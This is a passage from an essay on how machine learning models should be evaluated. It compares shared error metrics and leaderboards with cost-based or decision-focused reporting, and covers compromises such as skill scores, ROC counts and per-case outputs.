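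De Unánue and Sobrino go further and judge models by their effects. In one of their examples, a pretrial detention project compared its model with the rule court services already used. They say the model led to a smaller and more equitable jail population. They add that many organisations resist making their current practice explicit because it is often embarrassing. A paper that compares a new model only with other models doesn't have to describe that practice.

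### The case for shared error metrics

The most influential defence of the present system is that it speeds up progress. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes the rapid progress of machine learning to researchers sharing their data, sharing code that others can rerun within minutes, and competing in public challenges with a prescribed metric and a leaderboard. He says that fields with only one or two of these three practices advance noticeably more slowly.

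In his view, the neural networks that won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest matter less than people think. If another technique had won and attracted the same investment, it would have improved in much the same way. He points out that challenges had already brought face, fingerprint and speech recognition from poor results to human level before neural networks dominated the field.

That earlier record is Donoho's best evidence. We can't separate the effect of shared metrics from that of money and hardware using the past decade alone, since he estimates that the world's computing capacity has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began. But the gains clearly extended beyond leaderboards, without anyone having to put a price on a translation error. He mentions translation between languages when hardly anyone speaks both, and the protein structure prediction contest, where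 machine learning entries brought a sudden jump in performance.

Comparisons are unreliable without a common standard. According to *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025), research that applies machine learning to science suffers from weak baselines, selective reporting and inconsistent tests. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends that impartial third parties run the tests and keep part of the data secret.

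Researchers can also easily lose a common basis for comparing results. *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (2025) describes how this happened with Tox21, a contest in predicting whether chemicals are toxic. A popular collection of benchmarks later included the data but changed how they were prepared and divided into training and test sets. Researchers then reported results on "Tox21" that could not be compared with those of the original contest. Letting each research group choose its own prices would undermine comparison far more than these changes did.

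Prices also differ between companies. Models A and B are worth different amounts to the company that phones and the one that texts, so a paper that reported money saved would have to use one company's prices. Few banks would let researchers publish how much the bank loses to fraud. Casati and colleagues, who want benchmarks to reflect value, admit that researchers can't be expected to cover the full variety of real settings.

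The amount of money or number of lives saved also depends heavily on who the partner is. One of Wagstaff's six challenges for the field is to save 100 million dollars through better decisions. A tiny gain in fraud detection could do that in about a year at a very large payment company, but practically never at a small one. A conference that ranked papers by money saved would largely reward researchers for their contacts, since most academic groups, whatever their ideas, have no large company willing to run a live test for them.

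Broad criteria are also harder to measure than error. One of the 169 papers in the AutoML survey mentioned "business benefits" without giving a figure. Scriven and colleagues compared 25 commercial products on criteria such as ease of use and explainability, and often had to give vendors the benefit of the doubt because the software was secret. De Unánue and Sobrino cite work in which methods for explaining a model's predictions looked helpful in simplified tests but did not help people in realistic ones. An interpretability score is therefore also a proxy, and probably a worse one than AUC, because there is no agreed way to calculate it.

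Finally, one could argue that researchers should find out which methods learn well, and that the company that knows its customers and prices should evaluate the application. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish these two tasks and compare the second to judging a drinking glass, because a good glass for a toddler is a bad one for serving wine to your boss. The division works well when a method gives calibrated scores, since each company can then set its own threshold from its own costs.

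It works badly if the company simply copies the researchers' metrics, the risk Hutchinson and colleagues set out to study. The survey of data scientists that Siegel cited suggests the risk is real.

### Which arguments hold for which use

People use metrics to choose between models, to decide whether to deploy one, and to steer research. The arguments for and against reporting more than error metrics depend on which of these purposes a paper is meant to serve.

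The objection that costs differ between companies also applies to choosing a model by F1 or AUC, since a general ranking by either metric ignores those differences. Researchers can help without knowing a company's costs by publishing enough information for the company to apply its own.

Deciding whether to deploy a model requires comparing it with the company's present practice, and Hall (2016), in *The preoccupation with test error in applied machine learning*, argues that the comparison should be in money. He warns that a team can overfit the test data by repeatedly trying new versions of a model on it. He recommends testing models on live customers and keeping the one that earns most, as many companies already do with recommenders. This is good advice for a company with enough customers to run such tests, but it would be odd to require them of a paper about a new training algorithm, which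 has no present practice to replace.

A paper that claims a model is useful in hospitals or schools should describe the decision the model informs, what people do now, and how many people the change would help or harm, because readers may act on the claim. De Unánue and Sobrino argue that researchers could still build on each other's work if models were judged by their local effects. They compare this to medicine, where the principles of a clinical trial are the same everywhere but doctors have to test a drug separately for each condition. They limit their argument to models that inform decisions about people and institutions, and exempt work such as predicting protein structures.

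Donoho has the stronger case on steering research, where comparability matters most. But results are comparable because of shared data and fixed rules, and the rules can include prices for mistakes. The organisers of the Scania truck contest published such prices, and researchers could still compare their results on the same 5,045 trucks. Donoho's argument is therefore not a reason to choose accuracy over a cost formula.

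Wagstaff's best-known example is also weaker evidence than it seems. She notes that many researchers have competed to classify the irises and mushrooms in one popular archive, apparently without any effect on botany or mycology. The fault lies in the choice of problem. Measuring errors in euros would not have helped, because botanists did not need a better iris classifier. By contrast, many people wanted better translation, and a crude common score was enough to guide researchers towards it.

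Leaderboards are also poor guides when the differences between methods are small. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that the winning method often depends on the choice of test set, and that changing the random numbers used in training can alter a score by more than the reported gain. It argues that the field should judge papers by their ideas, with experiments tailored to each idea. Such experiments would suit a paper that explains why a method works, but someone deciding which of forty methods to try first would still need a common test.

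### Positions in between

The easiest improvement is to publish the counts used to compute the scores. If a paper gave only the AUC of models A and B, both payment companies would probably choose A. If it also gave the frauds caught and false alarms at two thresholds, each company could use its own costs to choose the right model. A full ROC curve gives the same information for every threshold if the paper also states the prevalence of fraud.

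Another easy addition is a baseline. Flores and colleagues suggest a skill score, which is 0 for a forecast that gives every case the same average risk and 1 for a perfect one. For the Brier score, this is

$$\text{Skill}=1-\frac{\text{Brier score}}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence. Model B's Brier score of 0.0074 looks nearly perfect, but giving every payment a 1% risk already scores 0.0099. B's skill is about 25% and A's is 17%. The skill score shows how much is left to gain, though it still averages over cost ratios that neither company faces.

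Researchers can also state the decision they have in mind. Pfab and Rothering, who tested the circuit-board filters, want researchers to set the criteria for success in applied papers before the experiments begin, which makes it harder to pick a flattering metric afterwards. Researchers who don't know the prices can give a range, as Flores and colleagues do for breast cancer, or plot value against the penalty for a wrong answer, as Casati and colleagues propose. A model whose curve is higher at every penalty is better for anyone whose situation fits the formula. If the curves cross, as they do for J and K, the reader can see the penalty at which the choice changes.

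When criteria don't fit into one formula, some researchers favour reporting a profile of separate scores. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) already noted calls to report energy use, model size and fairness beside the main score. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) plots each method's scores on several tasks as a shape, so a reader can see, for example, that one method copes with noise and another with little data. The paper also mentions averaging the scores. An average would give every task the same weight, whatever the reader needs.

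Profiles also give researchers more ways to look good. If ten equally good methods compete on seven independent criteria, each has about a 52% chance of coming first on at least one of them ($1-0.9^7$), and its inventors can highlight that one in the abstract. Organisers can limit this by fixing the criteria, the hardware and the test data in advance, as they already do for error. Speed and computing cost are easy to standardise. Interpretability and upkeep seem hard to standardise, so a plain description of them is probably more honest than a score.

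The most flexible solution is to publish each test case's score and true outcome, or the code and data to recreate them. Donoho writes that a reader with access to the code and data can rerun an experiment and add new measurements to it. A company could then calculate its own costs, and a regulator could compare groups, even if the researchers had considered neither question. If a file of payments included the amounts, readers could also check whether a model misses the largest frauds. But banks and hospitals, where the consequences of a mistake matter most, can rarely release such files.
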